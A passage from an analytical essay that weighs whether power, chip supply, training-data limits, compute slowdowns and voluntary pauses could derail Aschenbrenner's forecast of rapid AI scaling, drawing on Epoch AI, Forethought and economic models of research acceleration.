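or about 6 gigawatts (GW). American power stations produced 477 GW on average in 2023, so the country generates far more than enough. The hard part is getting 6 GW to a few sites. Builders can finish a gas or solar plant in under two years, but a new transmission line typically takes about ten, and new plants have recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection.

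So far, builders have kept up. Epoch AI lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle at 1.1 GW, with computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s and a cost of $35 billion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* has since named SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest, and finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, one site would reach 6 GW about two years after New Carlisle reached 1.1 GW, well before 2030. Epoch AI also reports that the record for computing power has doubled every seven months, or 0.52 OOM a year, which is almost exactly Aschenbrenner's trend for physical compute.

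Continuing these trends would still require enormous construction. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* quotes a later Epoch AI projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will need 9 GW and cost $200 billion. In its study of American power demand, Epoch estimated that all the country's AI data centres together had a capacity of only about 5 GW. Epoch also estimated that training, experiments and serving users each took roughly a third of AI power demand.

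The sites that already exist are nearly enough for the lower end of Aschenbrenner's forecast. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. If a company used all of New Carlisle for one run at 40 per cent utilisation, it could perform

700,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

which is 2 OOMs above GPT-4, the increase he called very likely by the end of 2027. Three OOMs would need ten times as much. With capacity doubling every seven months, a single site would take nearly two more years to get there, so a company would probably have to link several sites or train for longer to meet his deadline.

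Chip supply may be a tighter limit after 2027. In 2024, the bottlenecks were making high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and packaging it with the processor. By May 2026, memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That could mean memory is scarce, or just that each chip carries more of it.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

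Epoch's trend of 4x growth a year, starting from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2024, would have reached about 9 × 10²⁶ by September 2026. That is within the rough range for GPT-6 Astra, 6 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. But if the largest training run grows only 2.5x a year from there, it will reach 3–5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2030, a quarter or less of what Epoch judged feasible. A developer could make up the difference by training for longer or by using a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30 per cent of global AI compute in 2025, so their share could grow. But they also need chips to serve their users, and Epoch finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

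### The data wall

Text is harder to forecast than chips or power because nobody knows how much of it is useful. Under the Chinchilla recipe, a model should see about 20 tokens for each parameter. With six FLOP per parameter per token, a dataset of D tokens supports a training run of

6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

so ten times the compute needs only about three times the text. Epoch estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion different tokens, enough for a run of roughly 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At 4x a year, training runs would reach that limit around 2029.

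Aschenbrenner starts from the 30 trillion tokens left in Common Crawl after removing duplicates. The same formula gives 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than Grok 4 used. The two estimates of the text supply differ by a factor of 17, and because the formula squares the number of tokens, the compute estimates differ by a factor of almost 300. Filtering for quality could lower either figure, since the filtering that produced FineWeb, a web dataset, removed about 85 per cent of the tokens.

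Developers can also repeat text. A run 2 OOMs above GPT-4 would need about 84 trillion tokens, or nearly three passes through Aschenbrenner's 30 trillion, and a run 3 OOMs above it would need about 265 trillion, or nearly nine passes. The research he cites found that repetition had almost stopped helping after sixteen passes, so three should be manageable, while nine would probably waste a lot of compute. The data wall therefore threatens the $100 billion cluster he calls plausible more than the smaller one he calls very likely.

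Epoch thinks images and video might each contribute about as much as text. That would roughly triple the supply and allow training runs about ten times larger. But it isn't clear that such data would help a model reason or write software, so developers might be able to train larger models that aren't much better at research.

Synthetic data, meaning text generated by models, could in principle remove the limit. Epoch imagines a model writing training text for a successor trained with ten times its compute. Reasoning step by step might raise the older model's output to the successor's level of quality, while multiplying the compute needed to write it by ten. Under the Chinchilla recipe, the older model has about 0.316 times as many parameters as the new one, and writing takes two FLOP per parameter per token. Generating each token of training text would therefore take 2 × 0.316 × 10, or about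 6.3 FLOP per parameter of the new model, compared with 6 FLOP to train on it. The total compute needed roughly doubles, which uses up about 0.3 OOM of compute growth.

This would be a small amount to spend on removing the data wall, but the estimate assumes that the new text is as useful as human text of the same quality. Models trained too heavily on their own output can get worse. Generating more text also stops helping if nobody can reliably pick out the good answers. Like reinforcement learning, the approach works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result.

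Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts much of the sceptical case. It says that shortages of good text have already reduced the gains from larger pre-training runs, and that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept progress going in 2025. Developers have improved their data mostly by drawing on skills that people already have. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Once AI models match the best people, developers will run out of better human examples, and the models will have to create their own.

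Data on new techniques will also be scarce. Today's models learned about the Transformer from a huge number of articles, tutorials and programs that people wrote. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such collection will exist, and current models need far more examples than a person does to understand something new.

Forethought still expects AI to set off a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without much new hardware. It would be surprised if data shortages made this take more than twice as long. It argues that a constant percentage delay doesn't stop acceleration. If successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, a 50 per cent delay makes them take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each still comes faster than the last. This argument works only if the percentage delay stays roughly constant. If each advance makes good data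 much harder to produce, later steps might take longer.

Most of this optimism concerns the period after AI has matched human researchers, but Aschenbrenner's forecast is about reaching that point. Forethought thinks data shortages could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Models have plenty of code to learn from but little data showing good research judgement, and skills learned through reinforcement learning still seem to transfer poorly to other tasks. Companies might have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job.

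### What a slowdown in compute would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that slower compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute for experiments. This problem is separate from the fact that some methods work better at larger scale.

Their model has algorithmic efficiency A improving at a rate proportional to

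A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute used for experiments, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Over time, A settles into growing λ/β times as fast as E. If METR's time horizon rises as a fixed power γ of effective compute, and training and experimental compute grow together, then

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. If compute stopped growing, the horizon would eventually almost stop too.

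Whitfill and his co-authors tested the assumption about γ by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, and 95 per cent after they adjusted for how far each model's mix of parameters and text was from the Chinchilla recipe. The gains levelled off slightly at the top, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

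They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if the past trend continued. The delay grows to seven years at 80 per cent reliability, because models would have further to go when the slowdown began.

The forecast assumes a steady relationship between compute and task length, which has since become less convincing. METR's time horizon has grown faster since reasoning models appeared, while the largest training runs have grown more slowly than they did before GPT-4. Total research compute may have grown faster than those runs, but the model leaves out human and AI research labour. It therefore estimates the effect of a slowdown under the disputed assumption that experiments are the main limit on progress. Even if the forecast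 is right, a slowdown starting in 2028 would come too late to affect Aschenbrenner's deadline.

### Whether AI researchers could replace more chips

If AI systems can do research, a company might make up for slower growth in chips with more research labour. That depends on how well labour substitutes for compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard formula that gives both inputs equal weight, if compute stays fixed and σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double research output. If σ is 2, a hundredfold increase in labour raises output about thirtyfold.

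*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024 to estimate σ, which measures how easily labour and compute can substitute for each other. The baseline estimate is that they are strong substitutes. But if progress requires experiments as large as the best models, compute could still limit it. The data on research compute and wages are thin, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence on this question inconclusive.

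Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own development with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it requires

(return to research) × (extra research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and efficiency in natural logarithms. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that multiplying efficiency by e, or about 2.7, adds 6.5 points to the ECI. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much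 AI speeds them up.

Tripling efficiency adds about 7 ECI points. For efficiency to triple again the next year without more people or chips, those 7 points would have to triple the research effort. If each point raises research effort by 9 per cent, they would not quite double it. AI would still make research faster, but the improvement would fade unless companies kept adding staff and chips.

The comparison between 9 and 15 per cent is sensitive to the assumed growth rates. If efficiency improves 10x a year, as Epoch's reviewer guesses, while research inputs still triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so the current gain would be enough. If research inputs are growing faster than threefold, the threshold rises. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has increased recently, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration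 in the near future.

AI systems that do research also need chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can grow that much only if it starts at 1 per cent or less, so OpenAI can't repeat the increase. To use more AI labour, it will have to get more chips or run fewer experiments, unless the agents come to need less compute.

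An acceleration might also be temporary. AI is likely to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making code run faster on a chip. A program that already reaches half of a chip's peak speed can get at most twice as fast. After that, progress depends on research where AI may help less.

### Choosing to slow down

Companies or governments may decide to slow development before any of these limits forces them to. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that the main trends will continue, but it lists a change in investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons they might not. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training even though they had the money and chips to continue.

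A short pause loses little on Aschenbrenner's scale. At 1 OOM a year, stopping all work for a month would lose about 0.08 OOM, and for six months, half an OOM. Actual losses would usually be smaller, because builders would keep adding chips that the company could use when it resumed. When OpenAI cut reinforcement learning on its Astra-class models that August, it moved most of the computing to other models.

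A long pause across the industry could discourage investors from paying for the next data centres. It would almost certainly make Aschenbrenner's 2027 date wrong, but it wouldn't test his claim about what five orders of magnitude more effective compute can do, since developers would not yet have reached that level.
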